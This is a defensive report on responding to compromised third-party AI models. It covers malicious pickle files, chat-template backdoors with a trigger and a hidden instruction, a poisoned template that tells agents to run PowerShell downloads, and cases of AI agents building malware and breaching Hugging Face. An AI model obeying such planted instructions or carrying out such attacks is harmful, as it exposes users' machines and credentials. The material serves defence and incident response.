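# Responding when an adopted third-party AI model proves compromised

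## What is a compromised model, and what must a response achieve?

Many organizations use AI models they did not train. They download a model from a hub (a public site, such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish models), adapt it to their work and ship it in a product. A model is compromised when an attacker has tampered with it somewhere along that path, so that it harms people who load it or rely on its answers. The organization may learn of the tampering from a security company's report or from the hub, or it may only notice that the model's repository has disappeared.

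Deleting the downloaded model is rarely enough. Code that came with it may already have run and stolen passwords, and staff may have trained other models from it or passed it on to customers. How far the damage reaches depends largely on which part of the model the attacker changed.

### The parts of a model

The largest part of a model is its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. A configuration file describes the network's structure, such as how many layers it has. The tokenizer splits text into the units the network reads. A chat template, a small script usually written in the Jinja language, formats each conversation before it reaches the model and marks who wrote each message. Some models also come with Python code because their design is too new for standard software to support.

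A hub keeps these files together in a repository. Every change creates a new revision, which is an exact state of the repository identified by a string of characters called a commit hash. The publisher can change the files at any time, so Hugging Face's *Loading models* advises anyone who uses a model's own code to load a specific revision.

An attacker's code usually runs at load time, when a program reads the model's files into memory. In Hugging Face's transformers library, Python files from the repository are supposed to run only if the user sets an option called `trust_remote_code`. They then run with the same rights as any other program the user starts. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, counted 36,697 Hugging Face repositories with such code, 1.74% of about 2.1 million. They also tried four scanners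 of the kind Hugging Face relies on and got no findings in the code that runs at load time. This is weak evidence that the code is safe, because those scanners mainly inspect saved model files and not the Python files beside them.

A responder cannot rule out that a model's code ran just because the option was off. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes a flaw in transformers that let a model's configuration file trigger code execution. The library copied every field of that file into its internal settings, including a private one that could name another repository on the hub. It then downloaded and ran the Python package in that repository without a warning. According to Pluto Security, the attack worked on versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only where the optional kernels package was present. The public vulnerability record, OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), gives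 a wider range, all versions before 5.3.0. A responder in a hurry should start from the wider range and narrow it later. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-44513* records a similar bypass in versions of Diffusers, a library for image-generating and related models, before 0.38.0.

### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

Weights come in several file formats, and the format decides what can happen when a program opens them.

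Pickle is Python's general method for saving objects, and PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, still saves with it by default, according to its *Serialization semantics* (2026). A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loading program carries out in order. One kind imports a function, and another calls it with arguments from the same file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates the danger with a doctored file that runs an inserted line of code and then returns exactly the data the user expected. The demonstration prints a taunt on the screen, but a real attacker would leave that out, and the load would look normal.

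Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default restricted the functions that a pickle file may call. This does not protect older installations or scripts that switch the restriction off. Pickle files are also still in use. *DITTO* (2026), a study of recent and popular Hugging Face repositories, found 8,859 files with a valid result from the hub's pickle scan, of which 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Hugging Face warns that the scan is not foolproof. *PickleBall* (2025) notes that publishers who convert a model to a safer format often keep the pickle file next to the new one. A responder therefore has to find out which of the two files the software opened.

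Safetensors is the usual safer format. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* describes a file with a plain text header of at most 100 MB, which lists the blocks of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, with no instructions to carry out. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside audit found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. This protection covers only the weights file, so the flawed version of transformers would still have run the attacker's package however harmless the weights beside it were. A safetensors file can also hold a backdoor as well as any other file can. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present.

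GGUF, the third common format, packs everything into a single file so that the model can run on ordinary computers. Debian's *gguf.md* specifies a header, then a list of named settings, then the weights. Unlike loading a pickle file, loading a GGUF file does not execute a list of instructions. However, one of the named settings is the chat template, a program that runs every time someone sends the model a message.

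Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, turned the template into a backdoor without touching the weights. Let T be the original template, which turns a conversation m into the text that the model reads. The attacker picks a trigger phrase τ and a hidden instruction π, and replaces T with T′:

- T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ
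- T′(m) = T(m), in every other case.

The change takes fewer than ten lines. Across eighteen models, the trigger cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, while answers to ordinary messages were not measurably worse. The altered files passed every automated scan on Hugging Face. *BadTemplate* (2026) uses the same attack in formats other than GGUF, through templates stored alongside the tokenizer.

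A template can also attack the machine itself if the software that runs the template has a vulnerability. Fogel and colleagues cite a 2024 case in llama-cpp-python, a program for running GGUF files. Fixing the vulnerability does not stop a template backdoor, which uses only ordinary features of the template language.

Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* looked for poisoned templates in the roughly 156,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026, narrowed them to about 50 templates worth reading, and found nothing malicious. Three months later, Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates. The two counts probably define "distinct" differently, but the gap is too wide for the search to rule out poisoned templates. The practical lesson is to read the template inside the file the organization has. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) found that a repository's web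 page showed only the template of its first GGUF file, so an attacker could put a clean file first and a poisoned one after it. Hugging Face replied that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability.

### Four cases that need different responses

Malicious code in a model harms the machine that loads it, so the responder is dealing with an ordinary computer intrusion. They need to know which machines loaded the model, when, and which passwords and keys the code could access. A copy that nobody has loaded has done no harm yet. Models that staff trained from the compromised one may still be usable, provided nobody copied the code along with the weights.

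When the harmful behaviour is in the weights or the template, the machines may need no cleaning, but the model's answers are suspect, and so is any model built from it. It matters a good deal which of the two the attacker changed. A standard tool, whose manual Debian publishes, can write a new template into a GGUF file in one step, but no such tool exists for removing a backdoor from eight billion weights.

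The attacker may instead have hijacked a maintainer's account and uploaded a bad version to a trusted repository, or swapped the files in a mirror or local cache while the original stayed clean. Siddiq and colleagues describe both attacks. The responder then has to doubt everything from the compromised account, mirror or cache, including revisions that no report has mentioned. After a cache attack, checking the hub won't reveal the tampering, because the hub's copy is unchanged.

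Publishers also withdraw models for reasons unrelated to an attack, such as a licence dispute. The files still work, but the organization must determine whether it is allowed to keep using them and whether it still has what it needs to rebuild its products. On the first day, such a withdrawal can be hard to distinguish from the removal of a malicious model, because the repository is gone in both cases.

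Official guidance so far draws only part of this distinction. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from the US standards institute NIST, classes the compromise of a supplied model as an attack on AI, separate from harm through misuse or malfunction. Malicious code, a planted backdoor and a hijacked publisher would all count as attacks in that sense, but a licence dispute would not.

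### What people make from a model

A derivative is a model made from another one. There are five common kinds:

- A fine-tune is a copy of a model whose weights someone has trained further on new examples.
- An adapter is a small set of extra weights that someone trains on a base model and uses together with it.
- A merge combines the weights of two or more models into one, for example by averaging them.
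- A quantized copy stores the same weights less precisely, so that the model needs less memory.
- A distilled model learns from another model's outputs and contains none of its weights.

The attacker's change can spread through each of these routes, but not equally well. A quantized copy is still nearly the same model. A fine-tune starts from the compromised weights and may or may not keep the backdoor. An adapter has no effect until someone combines it with a base model, which may not be the one it was trained on.

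### The example firm

The example firm, an invented company, has several of these problems at once. On 3 March it adopted an 8-billion-parameter chat model (parameters are, roughly, the weights) at revision A, which is clean. On 20 March it moved to revision B. The firm's scripts allow the Python code that comes with the model to run, and in revision B that code sends the machine's environment variables to an attacker. These are settings a program receives when it starts, and they often include passwords and access keys. Revision B's weights also contain a backdoor.

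The report about B reached the firm on 10 April, 21 days after it adopted the revision. The exposure window, which runs from the first use of the bad revision to its confirmed removal, was still open. Ten copies of B existed at that point:

| Location | Copies of B | Copies loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Internal registry | 1 | 0 |
| Training server | 1 | 1 |
| Production container images | 2 | 2 |
| Laptops | 6 | 4 |
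| Total | 10 | 7 |

The internal registry is the firm's own store and list of approved models, and a container image is a program packaged with everything it needs to run. The attacker's code had a chance to run from seven of the copies, but not from the one in the registry. The registry copy may still be the most urgent to block, because staff fetch their models from there.

The firm had also made four derivatives from B: an adapter for customer support, a full fine-tune for ticket triage (sorting incoming requests), a 4-bit quantized copy of that fine-tune, and a merge that includes the fine-tune. It shipped the quantized copy to two customers. That copy takes up about 4 GB, compared with about 16 GB for the fine-tune at 16 bits per weight, so the customers' file does not resemble B on disk.

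Two more systems are easy to overlook. The firm trained its contract-search adapter on A but serves it on B, so the adapter is clean, but the answers it produces with B cannot be trusted. The firm also trained a small classifier on 200,000 replies written by the support assistant, which is B with the support adapter. The classifier contains none of B's weights, so it could have picked up anything harmful only through the text of those replies.

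### The six tasks of a response

1. Confirm the report: establish which revision it concerns, what is wrong with it and whether the organization has it.
2. Stop the use of that revision, and make sure that nothing can load it again.
3. Find every copy and every derivative.
4. Replace the credentials that the model's code could have read. This is called rotation: issuing a new credential and making the old one invalid.
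5. Rebuild, from a clean starting point, what staff trained on the model.
6. Tell the people affected.

A firm that worked through the list one item at a time would lose days it cannot spare. Each time one of the example firm's production services restarts, it loads B and sends the attacker its current environment variables. It makes sense to block B while the analysts are still checking the report, because a delay may give the attacker more passwords, whereas a false alarm would only interrupt service.

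Rotation cannot wait for a complete inventory either, since the attacker may already be using the stolen keys. On any single machine, however, the firm should stop B before rotating credentials. If it puts a new password into a service that still loads B, the attacker gets the new password too at the next restart. The firm should therefore stop B on the training server and then rotate the server's credentials at once, even if it has yet to locate the sixth laptop.

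The search for copies keeps adding work to the other tasks. If the firm finds a copy on another laptop on the third day, it has to replace that laptop's credentials too. The two customers won't know to stop using the 4-bit copy until the firm tells them, so it has to write to them before it knows whether the backdoor survived the fine-tuning and quantization. Rebuilding will probably take longest, and it depends on thorough confirmation. Revision A is clean, but on 10 April the firm has only the publisher's word for that, and the same publisher released revision B.

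## What has happened when published models proved malicious?

Researchers have repeatedly found malicious models on Hugging Face since 2024. In each case described here, the attacker planted either code that attacks the user's machine or a poisoned chat template. None involves a backdoor in the weights, so they offer far more evidence about intrusions than about models that give bad answers.

### Early finds

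In 2024 the software security company JFrog reported roughly 100 models that did something hidden when a user loaded them. Most looked like harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users. JFrog told the news site Ars Technica that ten were "truly malicious", according to an excerpt reposted by l33tdawg (2024). The number of flagged models can therefore be ten times the number that are malicious.

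In February 2025 another security company, ReversingLabs, described two models that used a trick it named nullifAI. Both opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets the attacker run commands on that machine. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025), the attacker got them past the hub's scanner by putting the harmful instruction first in the pickle file and a broken one after it. The scanner stopped with an error at the broken instruction and never flagged the harmful one. A program loading the file would have hit the same error, but only after opening the connection.

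Screenshots suggest that the two models had been online for more than eight months. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner. The models may not have put anyone in danger, because the attacker had compressed the files in a way that PyTorch's usual loading function cannot open. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of the technique. JFrog's researchers pointed out that researchers' demonstrations usually do no harm, whereas these models gave a stranger control of the machine.

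### Models that attacked on loading

On 27 March 2026, someone uploaded a repository called lqc_model to Hugging Face. Its configuration file described a small Qwen2 language model, but the repository contained no real weights. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) identifies the supposed weights file as a 10 KB pickle that opened a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. A real model of that design would take up about 300 MB by the report's estimate, so the file size alone was enough to expose the fake. At the time of discovery, each of Hugging Face's scanners showed either "No issue" or "Queued", because the attacker had used an old PyTorch format that PyTorch could still read but the scanners could not.

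The researchers behind the report found the model on 30 March, after three days and 108 downloads. They alerted Hugging Face, which removed it, and Amazon, which hosted the server. They told anyone who had loaded the model to:

- treat the machine as compromised
- look for connections to the attacker's address, and block it
- check for command shells that Python had started
- replace every credential the machine could reach.

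Nobody has shown that the attack worked on a real victim. The shell opens only if the attacker's server is listening when the model is loaded, and the researchers who examined the file did not report whether it was. They also do not discuss PyTorch's restricted loading, the default since version 2.6, which should have blocked the harmful call. A responder could use the PyTorch version to shorten the list of affected machines, but only after checking that no script had switched the restriction off. The responder would also need the commit hash of each copy, because the uploader changed the repository twelve times in two days and copies downloaded at different hours may contain different files.

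A later post on the same site, *Malicious ML Model Report*, concerns a repository named test-lora-weights (LoRA is a common way of making adapters). The researcher caught it by watching what it did while it ran, and reported it to Hugging Face on 5 May 2026. The post again recommends checking outgoing connections and replacing any secrets held in environment variables. The case is a reason to be wary of adapters too, despite their small size.

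The other attack of this kind came on 24 November 2026, and JFrog believes that an AI agent built it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes JFrog's findings. A new account published a model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned with three separate ways in:

- Python files that ran if the user had set `trust_remote_code`
- two malicious pickle files
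- a chat template that tried to break out of the restricted environment in which software normally runs templates.

The code collected the machine's environment variables. It also took the token that gives a program access to the cluster if the machine was part of a Kubernetes cluster (a system that runs containers across many servers). It then uploaded everything to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face.

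Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had uploaded the model. It stole data including an API key, a database password and the task list of ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive security work, which was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog concluded from this, with high confidence, that the agent had built, uploaded and tested the model, but could not identify the person directing the agent. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model. This one had no weights, so the pickle scanner had nothing to inspect, and the hub showed no warning.

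Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. Only two were finished attacks; nine were malformed test models, and the other two, judging by their names, were meant to receive stolen data. ThreatRoundup gives no download count, but this case has the best evidence about victims because JFrog could check the places where stolen data would have arrived, and it found them empty.

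ThreatRoundup advises users to read a model's Python files before allowing them to run, load a fixed revision, and use PyTorch 2.6 or later with its restriction on. It also suggests letting servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. Blocking uploads matters to the example firm, whose revision B steals environment variables in much the same way. If B also sent them to a Hugging Face repository, the firm's network logs would show only traffic to a site its machines contact every day, so analysts would have to look for uploads rather than unfamiliar addresses.

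### A fake copy of an OpenAI release

On 7 May 2026 the AI security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, then one of the most popular repositories on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes the repository as a close imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script, either `start.bat` or `loader.py`. Running the script started the attack.

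The script printed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing page. On Windows, that command downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, browser cookies, Discord data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys people use to log in to servers. On Linux and macOS, the command failed silently.

Because the command sat on an outside page, the attacker could change the malware without touching the repository. HiddenLayer saw one of the intermediate files change over time, and the same download site had served different malware on 26 April. A responder who knows the exact revision therefore knows which script ran, but not necessarily what it installed. The machine may also hold little evidence, because the malware launched through a scheduled task disguised as a Microsoft Edge update and deleted the task about two seconds later. It was not set to run again after a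 restart, since it could have finished stealing by then.

The repository gathered about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both figures almost certainly inflated. Its evidence for the likes is good, since 657 of the 667 accounts had names that fit one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. It offers no comparable breakdown of the downloads, so the real number could be almost anything below 244,000.

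Hugging Face confirmed that the repository broke its terms and removed it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with a nearly identical script under another account, anthfu, which had uploaded them on 24 April, 13 days before the discovery. The Hacker News (2026) also listed these six. Their names are useful because a firm's search for "privacy-filter" alone would have missed a copy of, for instance, anthfu's supposed DeepSeek model.

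HiddenLayer gave the fullest advice of any of the finders. It said that anyone who had run a file from the repository on Windows should wipe and reinstall the machine rather than try to clean it, and should not log in to anything from it beforehand. They should then replace every credential stored there. They should also end all browser sessions, even if they had saved no passwords, because a stolen session cookie can let an attacker in without a password or a second login step. They should move any cryptocurrency to a new wallet created on a clean device. HiddenLayer also recommended searching old network logs for the attacker's addresses to find other machines that had run the script. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* repeated most of this advice, but it relied entirely on HiddenLayer's account and so is not separate confirmation.

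### Five GGUF models

Hodgkinson's search in January 2026 found no malicious chat templates on Hugging Face, but some had appeared by November. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories, carried out on 26 November for the security site Malspark. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. All five were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning they had been altered to no longer refuse requests.

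Three of the models, all identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, came from an account called timdedid. Their chat template inserted a false system instruction whenever the user's latest message contained the words "What is". The instruction told any AI agent with access to PowerShell, the Windows command tool, to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack works only if the model obeys and the agent has permission to run commands. Malspark could not retrieve the script, so its purpose is unknown.

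The other two came from an account called Mir2k. The attacker had added a trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the computer, to the end of the model file. Programs that run GGUF models read only the parts listed in the file's header, so the model worked normally. (The safetensors loader refuses a file with extra data at the end.) The template included an instruction to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell. If the user copied and ran that line, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam, and it mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

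Published accounts differ on when the Mir2k files became dangerous. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, dates the uploads, which had clean templates, to 22 and 24 November and the template change to 26 November. 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, writes that the early files were completely clean. Düzgün contradicts this, reporting that the attacker planted the trojan first and rewrote the templates later. A file downloaded on 25 November therefore contains the trojan but nothing that prompts the user to start it.

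A responder could easily mistake such a copy for a harmless one. Its template looks innocent, and because the template is part of the file, its hash differs from that of the later version. But ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the final version of the PowerShell line searches the user's profile for the largest GGUF file and extracts the trojan from it. An old copy might therefore supply the trojan for a PowerShell line that came from a newer copy.

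Accounts also differ on whether Hugging Face had acted, but only because they describe different dates. All five repositories were still online when Düzgün published on 27 November. Cornelißen checked Hugging Face's API on 29 November and found all five disabled. Downloads stood at 2,428 on 27 November, and 黃 puts them at 2,807 by the time of the removal. Some of the 379 extra downloads probably came from people studying the malware, but nothing stopped ordinary users from downloading it too.

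The removal did not reach other sites. On 29 November Cornelißen found one of the timdedid models still available from Ollama, a popular program and download site for running models locally, where it had 173 downloads. Its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, matched that of the malicious file. A firm that has blocked a model from Hugging Face can still receive the same file from another site under a different name.

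Cornelißen advised users to look for the models on servers, in caches and in internal registries as well as on their own computers. If the trojan may have run, they should disconnect the machine, change passwords from a clean device, preserve the evidence, and then reinstall the system. They should not try to stop the trojan, because it marks its process as critical and ending it crashes Windows. Finding no traces does not prove that nothing happened.

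ThreatRoundup told users to delete the five models, while Cornelißen told them to delete nothing until they knew whether it would be needed as evidence. Cornelißen's advice is clearly better for an organization, because once the hub has disabled a repository, the organization's own file may be the only proof of whether staff had the version with the trigger. A copy that nobody can load is enough for that purpose.

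Düzgün also released a tool, gguf-radar, which looks for suspicious templates and hidden data and can rebuild a clean file without changing the weights. Cornelißen had not tested it and noted that its code had been public only since 27 November. He recommended reading the code first and running the tool in isolation, which is sensible for any new program used during an incident.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

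In the cases so far, strangers uploaded malicious models to a hub that had not been breached. In July 2026 attackers broke into the hub itself, which raised the question of whether they had altered models people already trusted. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI system that began with a malicious dataset. The intruder gained access to several internal clusters, a limited set of internal datasets and some credentials used by the company's services.

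Hugging Face found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (the small applications it hosts). It said its container images and published software packages were "verified clean". The claim about models is weaker. Verifying a file means comparing it with a copy or hash known to be good, while a lack of evidence may mean only that nothing suspicious turned up in the logs.

The company said it used AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, and from that worked out the timeline, the credentials involved and the real damage. It did not explain how it had verified the images and packages, or whether it had compared the stored models with earlier hashes. Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach* relays a later, narrower finding that the only customer content accessed was a set of solutions to security exercises, in five datasets. Hugging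 Face still reported no evidence of tampering with other models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

This is reassuring, but it is Hugging Face's account of its own systems. A firm has to rely on that account unless it recorded its models' hashes before July, in which case it can download the models again and compare the hashes.

The company advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. Firms that only download models should do this as well. A token may give access to private repositories, and one with write permission would let a thief replace a model the firm has published for its customers.

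### Downloads and infections

Nobody knows how many computers these models infected. A download did no damage until something else happened, and that differed from case to case:

| Models | Downloads reported | What still had to happen | Evidence of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| lqc_model | 108 | A user loads the file while the attacker's server is listening | None reported |
| privacy-filter | About 244,000, probably inflated | A user runs the script on Windows | None reported |
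| Mir2k, two models | 1,946 | A user runs the line that the model prints | None reported |
| timdedid, three models | 482 | The trigger words appear, and an agent obeys and may run commands | None reported |
| The AI agent's two models | No figure | A user loads the model with its code or pickle files allowed to run | Attacker's collection points empty |

The number of affected users can exceed the download count, because an organization may download a model once and share the file internally. The example firm could have fetched revision B a single time and still ended up with ten copies, seven of which somebody loaded. Düzgün writes that the number of users affected by the GGUF models can only be equal to or lower than the download count, which holds for people who download directly from the hub.

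Most of the figures also come from companies that sell protection against such attacks or people promoting a tool, who have some reason to make the threat look large. Malspark's headline gives a figure of more than 2,400 victims, but according to the article itself, Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The technical findings are more trustworthy than the headlines because the people who made them published file hashes and addresses that others can check, as Cornelißen did with the Ollama copy.

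The sample of cases is also skewed, because researchers mostly found these models by scanning files for suspicious code and templates or by watching what the files did when they ran. Neither method is likely to reveal a backdoor in the weights, so the absence of such backdoors from these cases is weak evidence that nobody has published one.

Researchers, security companies, journalists and the hub itself wrote these accounts. None comes from an organization that had adopted one of the malicious models, so they don't show how long it took to find every copy, how many credentials needed replacing or whether anyone had trained other models from the bad one. HiddenLayer and the finders of lqc_model both addressed their advice to people who might have downloaded the model before its removal. Neither mentions Hugging Face contacting those people, and a firm would be unwise to count on being contacted.

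## What do software practice and published guidance tell responders to do?

Security teams already have routines for software components that turn out to be flawed or malicious. These routines work well for the machines that loaded a compromised model, but less well for the model's weights and whatever staff have built from them. Guidance written specifically for AI fills only some of these gaps.

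### The usual response to a bad component

The main US guide to security incidents is NIST's SP 800-61. Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), divides the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, such as deciding who may shut down a service or keeping inventories and backups. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response.

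When the previous revision came out in 2012, incidents were fairly rare and usually over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues advise organizations to share lessons as soon as they learn them. They also dropped detailed instructions, which change too often and differ too much between technologies to fit in one document. Their guide therefore applies to models but has no steps specific to them. It mentions AI only in passing, as one of the risks to weigh.

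For a bad software component, the usual response has five steps:

1. A supplier or researcher publishes an advisory, which names the affected versions and the remedy. Responders check whether it concerns them and how serious it is.
2. They search the organization's inventories for the component. Nelson and colleagues recommend inventories that update automatically and include outside services.
3. They contain the problem, for instance by isolating a machine, and then install a patch or remove the component.
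4. They verify the repair. This means checking a backup for signs of tampering before restoring from it, and checking the restored system before putting it back into service.
5. They notify customers, regulators and others, as the law and their contracts require.

The flaw in the transformers library described earlier is easy to fix, because a firm can list its installed versions, upgrade the affected ones and check the list again. The firm still has to find out whether anyone exploited the flaw before the upgrade. Nelson and colleagues warn against looking only at the machines already known to be affected, because the incident may continue indefinitely on others.

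### Log4Shell and XZ

Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java logging library. If a program logged text that an attacker had specially written, the attacker's code could run. A fix came quickly, but many organizations didn't know where they had Log4j. Developers had packed it inside other products, sometimes several layers deep, so a company could be running it without having installed it. The first fix was also incomplete, so teams had to update the library again, and those that hadn't recorded where they found it had to repeat much of the search.

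A model can be just as hard to find. If the hub publishes an advisory about revision B, the example firm's two customers will have no reason to think it concerns their 4-bit copy.

The 2024 XZ case is closer to a hijacked model. A developer spent years gaining the trust of the XZ Utils project, which makes a compression tool found on most Linux systems, and then put a backdoor into its releases. Linux distributions that had adopted the backdoored releases went back to an earlier one. But the developer had also worked on earlier releases, so the distributions had to decide how far back was safe.

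The example firm faces the same question about revision A, which it adopted from the same publisher only 17 days before B. If an attacker took over the publisher's account, the firm needs to know when that happened before it can treat A as safe to return to.

### Where models differ from software

| | Software component | Model |
|---|---|---|
| What the advisory can name | A range of version numbers | Particular revisions, whose hashes have no order |
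| Repair | A patch to the faulty code | Different weights |
| Search | By name, version or hash | By hash for exact copies, but every derivative has a new hash |
| Verification | Check the version and test for the flaw | Tests can find a backdoor but cannot rule one out |
| After removal | The flaw is gone, though an intruder may remain | Models trained from it, or on its outputs, may still cause harm |

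A responder can work out which release came first from version numbers, but not from commit hashes alone. The repository's history shows the order, but it may disappear with the repository. An advisory about a single revision can also be too narrow. The uploader of lqc_model kept changing it, so a notice that named one revision would have left out most of the others.

The lack of a patch also affects the support adapter. A programmer can correct a few lines of a library and leave the rest alone, but nobody knows which of B's weights to correct. The publisher could release a clean revision C, and the firm could install it in minutes, but the adapter was trained to work with B. It might perform badly with C, and it might have picked up something harmful during training. The firm would have to at least test the adapter, and probably retrain it.

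A search by hash would find at most the ten exact copies of B. It would miss all four derivatives, the customers' files and the classifier trained on the support assistant's replies. Software has a milder form of this problem. Developers sometimes copy a library's code into their own programs, but a searcher can often still recognize file names or pieces of the code. A fine-tune has none of B's original weight files, and its weights may all differ slightly from B's.

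Verifying that a model has no backdoor is probably the hardest part. If the trigger is a phrase of three words, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible phrases, and trying a thousand per second would take almost 4,000 years. Detection tools search more efficiently than this, but a clean result still doesn't prove that there is no backdoor.

Most software practices carry over unchanged when the harm comes from code that ran when the model loaded. Responders isolate the machine, preserve evidence, replace the credentials and rebuild the machine from a clean source. Whatever the attacker changed, it also helps to use exact revisions, to have an internal registry that can block a revision, and to keep a copy of the last version that worked. Updating to the latest version is usually the remedy with software, but it needs care with models, because an update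 brought B into the example firm.

### Guidance written for AI

Three guides to AI incidents have appeared since July 2025, and all of them build on NIST's cycle. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, published the first, the *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025). The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) followed in October. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) is the least practical of the three by design. The institute presents it as an argument for preparing rather than a list of best practices.

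The Coalition for Secure AI supplies six sample playbooks, which are step-by-step procedures that software can partly carry out, but none covers a model that an organization adopted and then found to be compromised. Four deal with instructions or false information that an attacker feeds to a working AI system, and one deals with stolen cloud credentials. The sixth, on poisoned training data, is closest to the example firm's problem. Its only steps are to scan a training dataset for anomalies and have a person review the results. The firm could not start this playbook because it doesn't have B's training data.

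OWASP comes nearer with a chapter on supply-chain attacks. It recommends immediate containment, in proportion to the effect on the business. Responders should take the model offline if they can, after checking whether any critical process depends on its outputs. OWASP then gives separate steps for three situations:

- For a model developed in-house, remove the container, disable the endpoints through which programs reach the model, and disconnect its server from the production network.
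- For a model used through a provider's API, cut the connection, disable the code that calls it and rotate the associated secrets.
- For a malicious software package, list every version in use, check shared model files for signs that the problem has spread, and work out which teams use the package.

A model that a firm downloads and runs on its own servers doesn't quite fit any of these. The example firm would do best to follow the in-house steps, but they don't mention the registry its staff fetch B from. The firm would also need to rotate the secrets, a step OWASP lists here only for models used through an API.

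The two guides also differ on when to preserve evidence. OWASP puts it under post-incident activity, by which time the firm may have deleted the container that held B. The Coalition for Secure AI calls for forensic copies, including copies of the weights, before containment. Copying first is safer for the evidence, but it could leave B connected to the network while someone copies 16 GB. The firm can avoid both problems by disconnecting the server before copying its contents.

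Somebody also needs the authority to do this. In the coalition's sample division of duties, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer carries it out, and lawyers advise. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. For the support assistant, the plan might be to pass customers to human staff. Following this advice takes little effort and makes it much easier to decide early to stop B.

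### Copies and derivatives

The Coalition for Secure AI advises organizations to keep an inventory of their datasets, model files, prompts and software dependencies, and to log the model's name and version with each interaction. That would help the example firm identify the answers that came from B, provided the log recorded the model's revision as well as its name. But the coalition's workflow has no step for tracing other models that staff made from a bad one.

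The clearest instruction about derivatives is in OWASP's chapter on attacks on AI systems, not the one on supply chains. The attacks chapter tells responders to revoke access to suspect weights and fine-tuned variants, and to remove tampered files from shared locations, registries and build caches. They should also check the hashes and signatures of weights, tokenizers and adapters. This is good advice, but responders need to know already which variants came from the suspect model. Compromised files can also pass a hash check. The example firm's copy of B would match the hub's copy exactly, because the bad files came from the publisher's repository.

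The Japan AI Safety Institute describes a hypothetical case in which that knowledge is missing. One company retrains another's model for a customer, using data from several sources. The data contains labelling errors, and the customer's AI makes a serious misjudgment. Neither supplier has logs of the retraining, so nobody can find the cause, and the customer ends the contract. The case involves a mistake rather than an attack, but the example firm's two customers could end up in the same position. The institute proposes a bill of materials for AI that covers the whole supply chain and is updated as the systems change.

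The institute also rates AI systems by whether staff can see what a system is doing and why, and whether they can stop or change it. Staff who can stop or change a system but can't see what it is doing tend to shut down too much. The example firm would have this problem if it didn't know which of its models came from B. It could turn everything off, or guess which models to stop. The customers' 4-bit copy is in the worst category, because the firm can neither observe nor stop it.

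### Credentials

In the chapter on attacks on AI systems, OWASP tells responders to rotate the keys, tokens and secrets used during the exposure window. This is too narrow for the example firm, because revision B also took keys that were not used during that time, and the firm has to rotate those too.

Responders also need to time credential replacement carefully. Nelson and colleagues list password changes among recovery operations but allow recovery to begin during the response. The Coalition for Secure AI mentions revoking leaked keys as part of containment, but its summary of the plan puts key rotation later, with eradication and recovery. A responder who follows that summary literally could leave an attacker with working keys for days. None of the three sources explains how to work out what a model's code could reach when it loaded, which determines which credentials need replacing.

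### Restoring service

OWASP's supply-chain chapter offers five options for recovery:

- retire the model and adopt another
- return to a version known to be good
- retrain the model on verified data
- run it in isolation for limited purposes
- filter and monitor its outputs as a temporary measure.

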